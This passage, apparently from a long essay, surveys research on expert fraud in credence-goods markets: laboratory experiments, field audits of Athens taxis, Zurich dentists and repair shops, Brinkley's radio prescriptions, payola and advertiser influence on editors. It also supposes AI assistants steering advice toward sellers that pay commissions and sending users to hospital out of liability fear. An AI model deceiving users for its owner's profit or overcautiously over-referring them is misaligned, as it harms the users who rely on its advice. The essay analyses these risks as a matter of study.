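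| Liability | Neither competition nor reputation | 82% | – | 3% | 75% | 7.77 | 84% |
| Liability | Reputation | 76% | – | 8% | 70% | 7.56 | 72% |
| Liability | Competition | 99% | – | 6% | 70% | 5.42 | 92% |
| Liability | Competition and reputation | 98% | – | 13% | 66% | 5.24 | 96% |
| Verifiability | Neither competition nor reputation | 50% | 60% | 5% | – | 6.44 | 16% |
| Verifiability | Reputation | 60% | 38% | 12% | – | 6.60 | 30% |
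| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 53% | 13% | – | 5.19 | 34% |
| Verifiability | Competition and reputation | 93% | 36% | 19% | – | 5.58 | 46% |
| Both | Neither competition nor reputation | 82% | – | 3% | – | 7.46 | 81% |
| Both | Reputation | 76% | – | 7% | – | 7.39 | 71% |
| Both | Competition | 98% | – | 12% | – | 5.44 | 88% |
| Both | Competition and reputation | 99% | – | 9% | – | 5.49 | 93% |

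Liability had by far the largest effect. In the basic market, without competition or reputation, it raised trade from 45 to 82 percent and the share of the possible gain that was realized from 18 to 84 percent. Verifiability alone changed neither figure significantly. In a later set of single-round markets with human players, Erlei also found that liability made the markets more efficient but verifiability did not.

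The basic market with no rule did better than the theory predicted, partly because some experts were honest even though they had no incentive to be. About 27 percent of experts gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, while a similar share always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Customers in the basic market averaged about 1 point a round, both with no rule and with verifiability alone, when they could have earned a certain 1.6 points by not trading. They became warier after undertreatment, trading again only 32 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent after a round in which the expert had solved their problem. But they learned slowly, because a customer with a small problem never experiences undertreatment.

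The effect of reputation bears most directly on whether trust invites manipulation. When customers could recognise experts in the market with no rule, they traded more, and the experts' average profit rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points. Undertreatment did not fall. Experts overcharged less often, but this saved customers little because the gap between their two prices was usually small. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made customers too credulous. They also note that reputation worked much better in similar experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where customers noticed every instance of cheating. Customers in the Dulleck experiment often couldn't notice cheating and could not learn from one another.

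Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more customers, but it did not make experts more honest. Without any rule, the extra trade produced no overall gain, since most customers with big problems still got the cheap treatment. Under liability, competition raised customers' average profit from 2.12 to 4.56 points. Experts cut prices so far that they would have earned more by not trading.

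Verifiability looks more useful when combined with other conditions. With both competition and reputation, groups achieved 46 percent of the possible gain under verifiability, compared with 14 percent with no rule. Undertreatment was also significantly lower than under verifiability alone. But each of these combined versions had only six groups of eight players, and even the best result under verifiability was far below the worst under liability.

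### Why verifiability failed

In the basic market with verifiability, experts set the equal markups that were supposed to keep them honest less than 5 percent of the time. They most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, posting these prices in 38 percent of cases. These prices look fair because an honest expert would share the gain equally with the customer, at 4 points each for a small problem and 2 points each for a big one. But the markup is 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, so an expert earns 2 points less by treating a big problem properly than by giving it the cheap treatment.

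Customers did not avoid such prices consistently enough to force experts to change them. Under verifiability, even when customers could compare all four experts, about half chose one with the lowest price for the expensive treatment. Choosing this way makes sense with no rule, when experts are likely to charge that price anyway, but under verifiability a low price for the expensive treatment gives them more reason to undertreat.

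With verifiability in the basic market, even experts who had set equal markups overtreated 40 percent of their customers with small problems. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, traced this to how experts felt about their customers' earnings. They ran two new versions of the experiment with 128 participants, in which the software always set the high price at 8 and varied the low price.

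At prices of 4 and 8, both markups are 2 points, so standard theory predicts no fraud. In the last ten rounds, experts undertreated 10 percent of customers with big problems in one version and 24 percent in the other. They overtreated 33 and 53 percent of those with small problems. When the low price was 5, the cheap treatment was one point more profitable than the expensive one, and undertreatment rose to 74 and 78 percent. When the low price was 3, which only one version included, overtreatment reached 91 percent. Most experts therefore chose the more profitable treatment when the markups differed, but the theory failed to predict how they behaved when the markups were equal.

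When the cheap treatment is priced at 4 points and the expensive one at 8, the expert earns 2 points from either. A customer with a small problem is left with 6 points after the cheap treatment, which is all they need, but only 2 after the expensive one. An expert who dislikes earning less than the customer can therefore choose the expensive treatment and make their earnings equal without losing any points. Kerschbamer and colleagues could classify 53 experts from their choices, and fewer than a quarter behaved as standard theory assumes. Most of the 53 seemed to care about equality or about the total that both sides earned, and a few were spiteful.

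This mixture of motives also explains why the market with no rule did better than predicted. The theory predicted the worst outcome there, so a kind expert could only improve it. Envious or spiteful experts could only do harm in the market with equal markups, where the theory predicted the best outcome. Under liability, these motives have less room to change the result, because an expert cannot undertreat, and overtreatment costs the expert 4 points without hurting the customer, who pays the same price anyway.

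A company that runs an assistant has no obvious reason to envy its users, so envy probably wouldn't lead it to overtreat them. The experts' sensitivity to small differences in pay is more worrying. If the company would otherwise earn the same from two recommendations, even a small bonus from one seller gives it a reason to favour that seller. Many customers in the experiment looked at the wrong price. If users similarly look at the price of the product instead of what the company earns from it, they won't avoid an assistant whose owner accepts the bonus.

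### Liability outside the laboratory

The experiment shows the effect of liability when nobody can evade it. Outside the laboratory, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out, a badly repaired car may run for months and then break down for some other reason, and a patient may stay ill after the right treatment. Courts then have to decide who was at fault. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite American health plans that treat their members for a fixed fee. A plan with full liability should choose the cheapest treatment that works. But these plans have sought, and sometimes obtained, relief from liability, and patients complain that they provide too little care.

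Liability can also encourage overtreatment when experts are unsure of the diagnosis, which the experts in the laboratory never were. A doctor who is liable for missing an illness but not for ordering a needless scan has a reason to order the scan when in doubt. An AI assistant in the same position might send every user with a headache to hospital.

Overtreatment was rare in the experiment, although it is a major problem in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their experts set their own prices and almost never made the expensive treatment the more profitable one. Doctors often don't set their own fees, which may pay more for bigger procedures. Insured patients also have less reason to object, since they don't pay the whole bill. An assistant that earns sales commissions is more like the doctor, because sellers offer the commissions and a percentage commission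 pays the assistant's owner most for the most expensive product.

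## Fraud measured among taxi drivers, dentists, repair shops and financial advisers

Students played the experts in the 2011 laboratory experiment. To find out how often working experts cheat, researchers have posed as customers with problems they already knew the right answer to. In most of these field experiments, they also changed one thing about the customer, such as how much he seemed to know, and compared what the experts recommended or charged.

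Fraud is only one cause of wrong recommendations. A fraudulent expert knows what the customer needs but recommends or bills for something else. An incompetent expert doesn't know what the customer needs. Other experts believe in their bad advice firmly enough to follow it themselves. The cause matters because a fine that deters fraud won't help an honest mechanic find the fault.

### Taxi drivers in Athens

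Taxi rides are well suited to measuring fraud because incompetence rarely explains a detour. Any driver can find a well-known hotel, and passengers gain nothing from a longer route. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) tested drivers in Athens on 348 rides. Passengers travelled in sets of three, taking separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination, a minute or two apart. One played a local and only named the destination, in Greek. Another played a Greek visitor and added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English. Each carried a hidden GPS device that recorded the route.

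Taxi fares follow the same rules throughout Greece, so a driver could expect the Greek visitor to know the fares but not the route, and the foreigner to know neither. An earlier version of the paper, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011), gives the results for 174 rides in the most detail.

| Passenger | Likely to know the way | Likely to know the fares | Average distance beyond the shortest route | Share overcharged |
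|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| Greek visitor | No | Yes | 10% | 9% |
| Foreigner | No | No | 10% | 19% |

Across all rides, drivers overcharged 23 percent of foreigners and 6 percent of Greek speakers, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter's (2017) survey of experiments on credence goods. The difference in overcharging between locals and Greek visitors was not statistically significant. Drivers usually overcharged by inventing a surcharge or applying the night fare during the day. This added about 3 euros to the bill, whereas the average detour cost less than 1 euro.

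Getting lost doesn't explain the detours, because drivers would have got lost equally often with locals. The longer routes were no quicker, so drivers weren't taking them to save the passenger time. Foreigners' detours were also no longer than Greek visitors'. They should have been longer if drivers cheated foreigners because they are the least likely to complain to the authorities or to ride with the same driver again. The drivers who cheated seem to have picked whichever fraud the passenger was unlikely to notice.

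Most drivers were honest. More than three quarters of the foreigners paid the correct fare, although the driver would have kept any extra money and would almost certainly never meet them again. The published results did not show longer detours for passengers who looked rich, although the first 174 rides had seemed to.

An average like this can hide large differences between individuals. Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, found that New York taxi drivers who take detours almost always take them, while the rest almost never do. A passenger who gets a dishonest driver today will therefore probably get an honest one tomorrow. Someone who relies on a single AI assistant does not get a different adviser each time, and if its owner steers the advice on pensions, every user who asks about them may get steered advice.

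### A patient who needed no filling

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had a small spot of decay that had not gone through the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a spot, and four dentists who helped design the study agreed that he needed no treatment. He took the same x-ray to every visit and asked for a check-up.

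Fifty of the dentists, or 28 percent, recommended fillings. Each wanted to fill between one and six teeth, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. The average estimate was about $550.

The man dressed as a student on half of the visits. On the other half he wore a good suit and an expensive watch, and said he worked as a translator at a bank. On half of the visits in each role, he mentioned that he had sent his x-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions and was waiting for a reply. The table shows how often dentists recommended a filling, with 45 visits in each cell.

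| Patient's appearance | Didn't mention the website | Mentioned the website |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 38% | 27% |
| Well-off | 20% | 27% |

When the well-off patient didn't mention the website, he got significantly fewer recommendations for fillings than the student. This is surprising if dentists simply look for patients who can pay. They may have hoped to keep him as a patient, thought he was better informed, or felt more at ease with someone of their own class, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Mentioning the website had no significant effect.

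A dentist's spare time was a clearer predictor. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after about six working days on average, compared with about ten for the others. This fits Dulleck and Kerschbamer's advice to choose an expert with a long queue. Neither the number of other dentists nearby nor the practice's general price level made a difference. Dentists who owned their practice, and so kept the profit, were more likely to recommend fillings than employees, though this result is weaker. Dentists who displayed their prices as the law requires were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend fillings, perhaps because people who follow one rule tend to follow others.

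Money troubles may have a similar effect to an empty appointment book. In a study of German garages, Rasch and Waibel found that a garage had more incentive to overcharge if it was in serious financial trouble or cared little about its reputation.

The 28 percent is best read as an upper limit on deliberate fraud in this test, because some of the fifty dentists may have made honest mistakes. Incompetence could also explain free appointments, since patients may avoid bad dentists. But the researchers chose a case that leaves little room for error, and a dentist who misread the x-ray would have done so whatever the patient was wearing.

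### When someone else pays the bill

*Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, by Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, reports a second experiment with Athens taxis, which varied who the driver thought was paying. In 400 rides, all passengers told the driver in Greek that they didn't know the city. Half also asked for a receipt and said their employer would reimburse the fare. According to Quartz, a news site, drivers were 17 percent more likely to overcharge these passengers, whose fares were 7 percent higher. The extra money came from false charges, not detours. A receipt is evidence of what the driver charged, but a reimbursed passenger has little reason to check it.

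The effect was much larger at Austrian computer repair shops. The average bill was about 70 euros, and it rose by more than 80 percent when the shop learned that an insurance company would pay. The shops mostly billed for time they hadn't worked, and some replaced parts unnecessarily, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*. Surveyed shops attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about cost.

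Some of this might be innocent, since a considerate technician might fit a new part to be on the safe side if the insurer is paying, but that can't explain invented hours. An experiment in Chinese hospitals makes an innocent explanation less likely for doctors too. Gottschalk and colleagues describe how Lu (2014) varied whether a patient had insurance and whether the doctor would earn a share of the drug sale. Doctors prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients only when the doctors earned a share. If they had just thought that insured patients could afford better medicine, they would have prescribed it either way.

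An employee who asks an AI assistant to find a hotel on the company's account is in much the same position as the reimbursed taxi passenger. If the assistant picks an overpriced hotel, the employee loses nothing, and the company pays the difference without having seen the alternatives.

### Advisers who earn more from some products

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise two experiments on financial advice in which the adviser's pay depended on what the client bought. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent undercover clients to financial advisers, who generally favoured products that served their own interests, such as those with high commissions. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) had people ask life insurance agents in India for advice. The agents commonly recommended policies that raised their commission and did not meet the customer's needs. As few as 5 percent of their recommendations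 were suitable.

This is far worse than anything found among taxi drivers or dentists. The comparison is rough, because 5 percent is the low end of the results and experts can disagree about which policy suits a customer, whereas the shortest taxi route can be measured. Still, there are reasons to expect more bad advice about life insurance. An agent may earn far more from one sale than a taxi driver does from a false surcharge, and the customer may not discover the mistake for decades, if ever.

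Ordinary medical records show a similar pattern. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite research by Baker (2010) on American doctors who bought their own MRI scanners and could then bill for scans instead of referring patients elsewhere. The number of scans they ordered rose sharply. The study did not establish which patients needed a scan, so some of the extra scans may have been useful, but the timing suggests that being able to bill for them influenced the doctors' decisions.

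Advice that consistently raises the adviser's pay is unlikely to come from simple ignorance, but it may not be fraud either. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that financial advisers put their own money into the costly products they recommended. A dishonest adviser who knew a fund was a bad buy would sell it to clients but keep his own savings somewhere cheaper.

### Incompetent mechanics and sincere advisers

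The causes can be hard to tell apart in car repair. *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) describes how the economist Henry Schneider loosened a battery cable in his used Subaru, drained some of the coolant and took the car to 40 garages. Using a memorised script, he told each garage that the car sometimes didn't start and asked for a thorough inspection. Only 27 garages reported the loose cable, and only 11 reported the low coolant. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, more than half of the repairs carried out in the experiment were unnecessary.

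Schneider acknowledged that he could not rule out incompetence. Missing the low coolant looks like carelessness, since topping it up would have been an easy and honest sale. The cable is more ambiguous, because a mechanic who didn't mention it may have been incompetent or may have seen a chance to sell a new battery.

Some unnecessary repairs may also come from habit. In a laboratory experiment by Beck and colleagues (2014), described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, professional car mechanics were more likely than other participants to provide unnecessary services, possibly because they had learned rules of thumb in their training. A mechanic who was taught to replace worn parts before they fail can overtreat customers without meaning to cheat them.

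Advice can be captured even when the adviser sincerely believes it. Suppose a fund company trains its sales staff to admire its most expensive funds, and they come to believe what they were taught. The company then has a lasting influence over their recommendations, even though none of them has lied to a client. Similarly, an AI model that learned about insurance mainly from one insurer's brochures could give advice shaped by that insurer's interests without deceiving anyone.

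An AI assistant has no private investments to compare with its recommendations, but in other ways it is easier to test than a dentist. The Swiss patient could visit each of the 180 dentists only once, so no dentist saw both outfits. Researchers can put the same question to an assistant thousands of times, changing only how much the user seems to know or which product pays the assistant's owner. If the advice gets worse only for users who seem ignorant, the assistant's own lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, as it was for the taxi drivers.

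### How far ignorance stands in for trust

None of these experiments directly varied how much the customer trusted the expert, and ignorance is different from trust. A tourist who doesn't know the way may still be suspicious of the driver, while a doctor may trust her own surgeon completely. Both ignorance and trust make fraud less likely to be discovered, because the customer either can't check for it or doesn't try. The Athens drivers seemed to respond to the chance of being found out, so they would probably exploit trust as well if they could recognise it.

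The experiment with reimbursed passengers comes closest to testing this. All the passengers said they did not know the city, and as Greek speakers they could all be expected to know the fare rules, but some had less reason to check the fare. Drivers added false charges that an attentive Greek passenger could have spotted, so cheating increased among customers who were able to check but unlikely to bother.

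Even so, a reimbursed passenger loses nothing, whereas a trusting customer who discovers a fraud may feel betrayed and never come back. Taxi drivers have little repeat business to lose, so the Athens experiments don't test the main reason trust might keep an expert honest. Schneider tested whether repeat business mattered by posing as a one-off customer at some garages and as a likely repeat customer at others. The garages did not treat the likely repeat customer significantly better. Balafoutas and colleagues also note that a driver may feel ashamed or guilty when a passenger discovers the fraud. An expert might feel this more strongly towards someone who trusted him, but a company's pricing software has no such feelings.

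When the Swiss patient mentioned the website, he showed that he did not fully trust the dentist. Across both outfits, 27 percent of dentists recommended a filling when he mentioned it, compared with 29 percent when he didn't. With only 90 visits of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points. But dentists who heard about the website were, if anything, more likely to bill him for unnecessary extras during the examination, on 18 visits compared with 9.

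Specific knowledge seems to protect customers better than a general hint that they might check the advice. Gottschalk and colleagues contrast their result with experiments by Currie and colleagues, who sent students with flu-like complaints to doctors in Chinese hospitals. The doctors earned money from the drugs they prescribed. When students showed that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics, the share of visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell from 64 to 39 percent. A dentist can dismiss a second opinion from the internet as a misreading of the x-ray, but a doctor can't easily argue with a patient who already knows the right answer.

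*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) advises customers to seem informed even if they are not, for example by mentioning an imaginary doctor in the family. That may work in a single conversation with a stranger, but the pretence is harder to maintain with an AI assistant that has a record of months of questions. The assistant's owner could use that record to estimate what a user knows and how often the user accepts the first answer. A direct test of trust would hold the customer's knowledge constant and vary only how often they appear to accept the first answer. For example, the same patient, with the same x-ray, could tell half of the dentists that he always gets a second opinion and the other half that he always does what his dentist recommends.

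## How radio, press and online recommendations were captured

A dentist who recommends a needless filling earns one patient's fee, but a broadcaster, magazine or review site, like an AI assistant, can give bad advice to thousands of people at once. Sellers therefore have much more to gain from influencing it. Sellers have paid for favourable mentions since before radio existed, and court cases, congressional hearings and economists' studies document their methods.

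### The doctor who prescribed by radio

John R. Brinkley became famous in the 1920s for implanting goat glands in men who hoped to feel young again. *The Roguish World of Doctor Brinkley* (Carson, 1960) gives the usual price as $750. In 1923 Brinkley opened a radio station, KFKB, in the small town of Milford, Kansas. It offered farmers music, weather reports, livestock prices and Bible talks, and advertised his hospital.

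By 1930 Brinkley was spending three half-hours a day on a programme called the Medical Question Box. He read out listeners' letters about their symptoms, told them what was wrong and prescribed remedies identified only by number. He advised a woman called Tillie, for example, to take Women's Tonic 50, 67 and 61 for three months. According to Carson, a secretary chose 25 or 30 letters for each programme and threw the rest away. Brinkley usually leafed through the chosen ones on his way to the microphone.

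At first he sold the remedies by post. When druggists complained that customers were asking for remedies they didn't have, he sent them his formulas. They mixed and sold the remedies and paid him a dollar for each prescription. About 500 druggists took part, by Carson's count. They charged between $3.50 and $10 for remedies that were often just aspirin or castor oil, which any Kansas drugstore sold for $1.50 or less. Time magazine quoted him sending a woman with dizzy spells to a named drugstore for two remedies, at $5 and $7.

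Many listeners presumably bought remedies they didn't need, and they paid several times the normal price. Brinkley also told people with symptoms of stomach ulcers to take his Number 60 remedy instead of seeing their own doctor, who might want to operate.

In a broadcast on KFKB on 1 April 1930, Brinkley prescribed for 44 patients and told 34 of them to buy between one and four of his own remedies, according to the court judgment in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (Robb, 1931). The judgment also gives the station's income for February to April 1930.

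| Source | Income | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Druggists' fees | $27,856 | 73% |
| Brinkley's hospital | $6,500 | 17% |
| Everyone else | $3,545 | 9% |

The druggists' fees come to about $2,200 a week. Carson estimates $14,000 a week by assuming that each druggist sold four prescriptions a day, and he repeats a bankers' rumour of about $10,000. Both figures are far too high for those months unless much of the money bypassed the station.

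Brinkley earned a dollar each time a listener followed his advice, so his income grew with his listeners' trust, like the gain N·f·m in the earlier illustration. To increase that trust, he brought his wife and small son on to the programme. He also accused other doctors of operating for money, which gave listeners a reason not to ask for a second opinion. The station's ordinary programmes may also have helped. A farmer could check the livestock prices it broadcast at the next market, and if they were right, he might also trust the owner's advice about kidney stones.

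Other companies could see what a recommendation from Brinkley was worth. After he recommended Merck's sodium borate powder for losing weight, orders swamped the drug company, which at first couldn't explain the demand.

### How he lost his licence and kept his listeners

When KFKB's licence came up for renewal in the spring of 1930, the American Medical Association and other medical societies brought charges against the station. The *Kansas City Star* joined the campaign. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the newspaper owned a rival station and was losing drug advertising because of Brinkley. These opponents had their own reasons to expose him, but they could also see a pattern across many patients, whereas each listener knew about only one case.

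The Federal Radio Commission, which then licensed American stations, voted three to two on 13 June not to renew KFKB's licence. Its reasons are in the printed record of the appeal, *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission* (Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia, 1930). The Commission held that answering individual letters on air was private communication, which an international convention did not allow under a broadcasting licence. It also held that Brinkley endangered public health by prescribing for patients he had never seen, and that he ran the station only in his own interest, although a licence holder is a trustee for the public. The two dissenting commissioners wanted to give KFKB a probationary licence on condition that he stopped prescribing. They did not object to his promoting the hospital, and compared this to large electrical companies promoting their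 business on their own stations.

The station argued that the refusal was censorship, which the Radio Act forbade, and that the Medical Question Box took up only a tenth of its airtime. The court disagreed. Robb reasoned that the Commission had not inspected any programme before it went out and was entitled to consider the station's past conduct. He wrote that broadcasting should not be "a mere adjunct of a particular business". Kahn, in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, dates the ruling to 2 February 1931.

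Neither the Commission nor the court based its decision on the secrecy of Brinkley's dollar fee. Listeners heard him call the remedies his own, so they could guess that he profited from them even if they didn't know about the fee. Announcing it would probably have changed few minds.

Bad publicity didn't end Brinkley's popularity either. A few months after the Commission's decision, he ran for governor of Kansas as a write-in candidate and came third. The winner beat the runner-up by 251 votes out of about 600,000, according to Braudaway's local history, *Radio XER & XERA*. Many of Brinkley's followers seem to have believed his explanation that jealous doctors were persecuting him for healing the sick, whereas the illustration of how exposure deters steering assumed that users leave once they find out.

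He then moved his broadcasts to Mexico. The chamber of commerce in Del Rio, Texas, invited him to build a station just across the border, and in 1931 he began broadcasting from there with 100,000 watts, twenty times KFKB's power. He later raised this to 500,000. When the US government stopped him from crossing the border, he broadcast by telephone from a hotel in Del Rio. When it banned that too, he sent recordings. Mexico closed the station in 1934, but he got a new permit and was back on the air at the end of 1935. The Mexican army dismantled the station in 1941, after the two governments had settled a dispute over frequencies. By Carson's count, the radio prescription business lasted thirteen years, most of them after the Commission's refusal.

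### From song plugging to payola

Music publishers paid performers long before radio. *Payola*, a set of teaching notes by the economist Maloney, traces the practice to the nineteenth century, when members of the family behind Novello, a London publisher, sang the songs whose sheet music it sold. Other publishers offered singers a share of the royalties. By the 1910s, publishers paid American vaudeville singers so often that the trade had a name for it, "plugging", though some singers took the money and didn't sing the song.

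Music publishers tried several times to stop paying for plugs. A publisher could gain by paying when its rivals did not, but if they all paid, each had the expense with little advantage. The manager of the magazine *Variety* persuaded all the big publishers to join an association against plugging, yet they continued to pay. A pluggers' union founded in 1939 tried fining publishers, but by 1944 some pluggers were making the payments with their own money.

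*Variety* coined the word "payola" in 1938, according to Katunich (2002), in *Time to Quit Paying the Payola Piper*. As radio became the main way to sell records, record companies turned to disc jockeys. Time's *Show Business*, published during the scandal, describes an "Album of the Week" offer at a Detroit station. For $350 a week, for at least six weeks, the station would play a record 114 times a week, or about $3 a play. It ran a commercial before and after each play, so an attentive listener could have suspected a sale. Other financial interests were harder to see. One Detroit disc jockey had bought 15 percent of a record distributor in his wife's name, and Dick Clark, the best-known presenter of pop music on television, owned three music publishing companies. A presenter who owns part of a song's publisher profits from playing the song, even if nobody bribes him.

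In November 1959 a House subcommittee that had just investigated rigged television quiz shows began looking into payola, the practice of secretly paying disc jockeys to play records. It concentrated on disc jockeys, small record companies and rock and roll, and it found bribes and tax evasion. Alan Freed, one of the first disc jockeys to champion rock and roll, lost his job for taking payments, while the television host Dick Clark was cleared.

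### The law of 1960 and the independent promoters

Congress amended the Communications Act in September 1960. Section 317 requires a station that is paid to broadcast something to say on air that it was paid and by whom. A new section 507 (47 U.S.C. § 508) requires employees who take such payments, and anyone who makes them, to tell the station. Those who violate section 507 can be imprisoned for up to a year and fined up to $10,000.

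A record company may pay for airplay as long as the station tells its listeners. Katunich found that stations rarely made these announcements, because they interrupted the music and spoiled the impression that the station had picked the best records. This suggests that stations thought listeners cared whether someone had paid for a song, and that a reputation for impartial choice was worth money.

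The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the law, interpreted it broadly. A station had to make an announcement if it accepted more free copies of a record than it needed for broadcasting. In one case the FCC objected to listeners sending a disc jockey small sums to play their dedications. But it investigated only after a formal complaint, and listeners cannot tell when someone has secretly paid to have a song played.

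Record companies got round the law by paying independent promoters, who passed money to stations as support for promotions and prize giveaways. The FCC had ruled in 1966 that hidden payments to a third party also required an announcement, but a chain of intermediaries made it harder to prove that anyone had paid for a particular song. The system also favoured companies that could afford a promoter. By the early 2000s record companies were releasing thousands of songs a year, and a typical station added about 250 of them to its playlist.

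New York's attorney general pursued payola under state law. Macmillan's *Manipulating Playlists with Payola* lists settlements of $10 million from Sony BMG and $5 million from Warner Music in 2005, and $12 million from Universal in 2006. Investigators had found that record companies were bribing station staff with things like baseball tickets, hotel rooms and laptops. In 2007 four of the largest radio companies, CBS Radio, Clear Channel, Citadel and Entercom, settled with the FCC for $12.5 million. They also promised independent record labels 8,400 half-hours of airtime over three years.

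The settlements totalled $39.5 million, divided among seven large companies in an industry that Katunich valued at $12 billion a year. Reidel (2010), who opposes the payola ban in *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement*, suggests that the settlements may have been a bargain, since the companies avoided charges that could have led to stations losing their licences. By 2010 such agreements covered more than a thousand stations.

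The FCC returned to the subject in February 2025, warning stations against offering airplay to musicians who performed at station events for little or no pay. Most people now listen to music through streaming services, which the broadcasting law does not cover. Spotify lets musicians and record companies accept a lower royalty on chosen songs in return for more recommendations from its software. This closely resembles paying a disc jockey for airplay, except that Spotify itself sets the terms and collects the money.

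### The economists' defence of payola

Coase (1979), in *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting*, argued that record companies' payments for airplay had a useful purpose. Airtime is valuable because a station's hours are limited and playing a song helps to sell it. If record companies can bid for airtime, it should go to those that expect to gain most. Those should be the companies with songs that people will like once they hear them, because paying to promote a dull record wastes money.

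Coase also suspected the motives of those who wanted to ban payola. Maloney repeats figures showing that the four biggest record companies, Capitol, Columbia, Decca and RCA Victor, had 78 percent of *Billboard*'s top ten hits from 1948 to 1955. Their share then fell every year, to 66 percent in 1956, 40 percent in 1957 and 34 percent in 1959, as small companies succeeded with rock and roll. Most of the lobbying for a ban came from the record industry, while station owners knew about the payments and didn't object. The timing fits Coase's suspicion, but it does not show how much payola contributed to the big companies' decline, since teenagers wanted Elvis Presley whether or not anyone paid for airplay. A ban might also benefit listeners even if it protects established companies.

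Bertram (2005), in *Department of You Couldn't Make This Up*, read a summary of Coase's argument in the *Financial Times* and mocked it as a theory that bribes help people learn what is best. The joke draws attention to the listener, whom the theory tends to leave out. Someone who hears a disc jockey play a record every evening may conclude that a person who knows music thinks highly of it, and buy it for that reason. If the record company paid for those plays, they are much weaker evidence that the record is good. The FCC has similarly objected that payola deceives listeners about the quality of songs.

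Reidel replies that stations already choose songs to attract the people advertisers want to reach, not on merit. In his example, a station with two listeners can play one song, by either Taylor Swift or Barbra Streisand. Together the listeners value the Streisand song at $16 and the Swift song at $15. McDonald's will pay $10 to advertise beside the Swift song, because her fans eat more burgers, but nothing to advertise beside the Streisand song. Either song costs the station $5, so it plays Swift's. If payola were allowed, Streisand would pay up to $25, since airplay would bring her $20 in downloads and a $5 fee, and the station would switch to her song.

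The listeners get the song they prefer only because, in Reidel's numbers, it also earns its singer more. Suppose one listener valued the Streisand song less, so that it was worth $12 to the two listeners together. Streisand could still outbid Swift and McDonald's, who could pay at most $16 between them, and the station would play her song even though the listeners preferred the other. Payola rewards songs that bring in money, and these are often but not always the popular ones.

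*The Competitive Effects of "Consideration Payments"* (Rennhoff, 2009) studies the effects of the 1960 law, using airplay data and a measure of variety based on the musical styles of artists in *Billboard*'s charts. After the ban, musical variety and total record sales fell, but smaller record companies may have found it easier to get on the air. A likely reason for the loss of variety is that stations risk losing listeners when they play unfamiliar music, and the payments had compensated them for that risk.

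The result on sales and variety supports Coase. The result on small companies fits less well with his account of who wanted the ban, because if payola had been the newcomers' main way to compete, they should have done worse without it. Both results are somewhat uncertain because the law applied to the whole country at once and popular music was changing quickly for other reasons.

### Whether payments rose with trust

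If trust attracts manipulation, record companies should have paid the most trusted disc jockeys the most. Maloney argues that they would, because a disc jockey's popularity depends on listeners' confidence in his recommendations, and more popular disc jockeys attract more payola. He gives no figures, and bribes are seldom publicly recorded. Katunich cites a press report that it generally cost more to get a song on to urban stations because competition there was fiercer.

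Even good figures might not show whether record companies were paying for listeners' trust or only for a large audience. Repetition alone can make people like a song, so a company might pay a disc jockey with a million listeners even if none of them respected his taste. As with AI assistants, a fair test would have to compare presenters who have equally large audiences but are trusted to different degrees.

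Brinkley's fees are better evidence, because he earned them only when a listener went to a drugstore and bought what he had prescribed. Listeners were already asking for his remedies when the druggists came to him, so the payments clearly came after the trust. This is only one case, and an extreme one.

### Advertisers and the press

An advertiser can also pay a publication to keep quiet. Around 1900, American newspapers earned a great deal from advertising patent medicines, branded remedies that usually had secret ingredients and needed no prescription. *The Patent Medicine Conspiracy Against the Freedom of the Press* (Sullivan, 1905), an article in *Collier's* magazine, exposed a clause in the manufacturers' advertising contracts that cancelled the contract if the newspaper's state passed a law restricting the sale of such medicines. Frank Cheney, who made a remedy called Hall's Catarrh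 Cure, told other manufacturers that he had signed contracts with between 15,000 and 16,000 newspapers and that only one had objected to the clause. He was boasting, so the number may be too high.

The clause gave every publisher who signed it a financial reason to oppose regulation and to leave out news that might encourage it, without requiring anyone to print a lie. Readers were unlikely to notice, because they could not see the articles a newspaper had decided not to run.

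Financial magazines offer a more recent case, with better data. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2006) compared publications' mutual fund recommendations with the advertising they had sold to fund companies. In three personal finance magazines, a fund was more likely to be recommended if its company had advertised more, even after controlling for the fund's characteristics and earlier mentions. Two national newspapers, which depended much less on fund advertising, showed no such bias.

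Readers put money into the funds that the magazines recommended. Those funds did not earn unusually good returns afterward, but neither did the funds that the magazines would probably have chosen without the bias, so readers seem to have lost little. Advertisers apparently influenced which of several similar funds a magazine picked. This sort of capture can last for years, because even a careful reader who followed the fund's results would find nothing wrong.

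Governments have paid for favourable coverage too. Maloney describes how the US Department of Education paid the newspaper columnist Armstrong Williams about $250,000 to promote an education law. Some newspapers dropped his column when this became public in 2005. Maloney doubts that Williams wrote anything he didn't believe, and thinks the money mainly led him to write about that law instead of something else. But readers who saw him return to the subject would have assumed that he himself had judged it important.

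### Fake reviews

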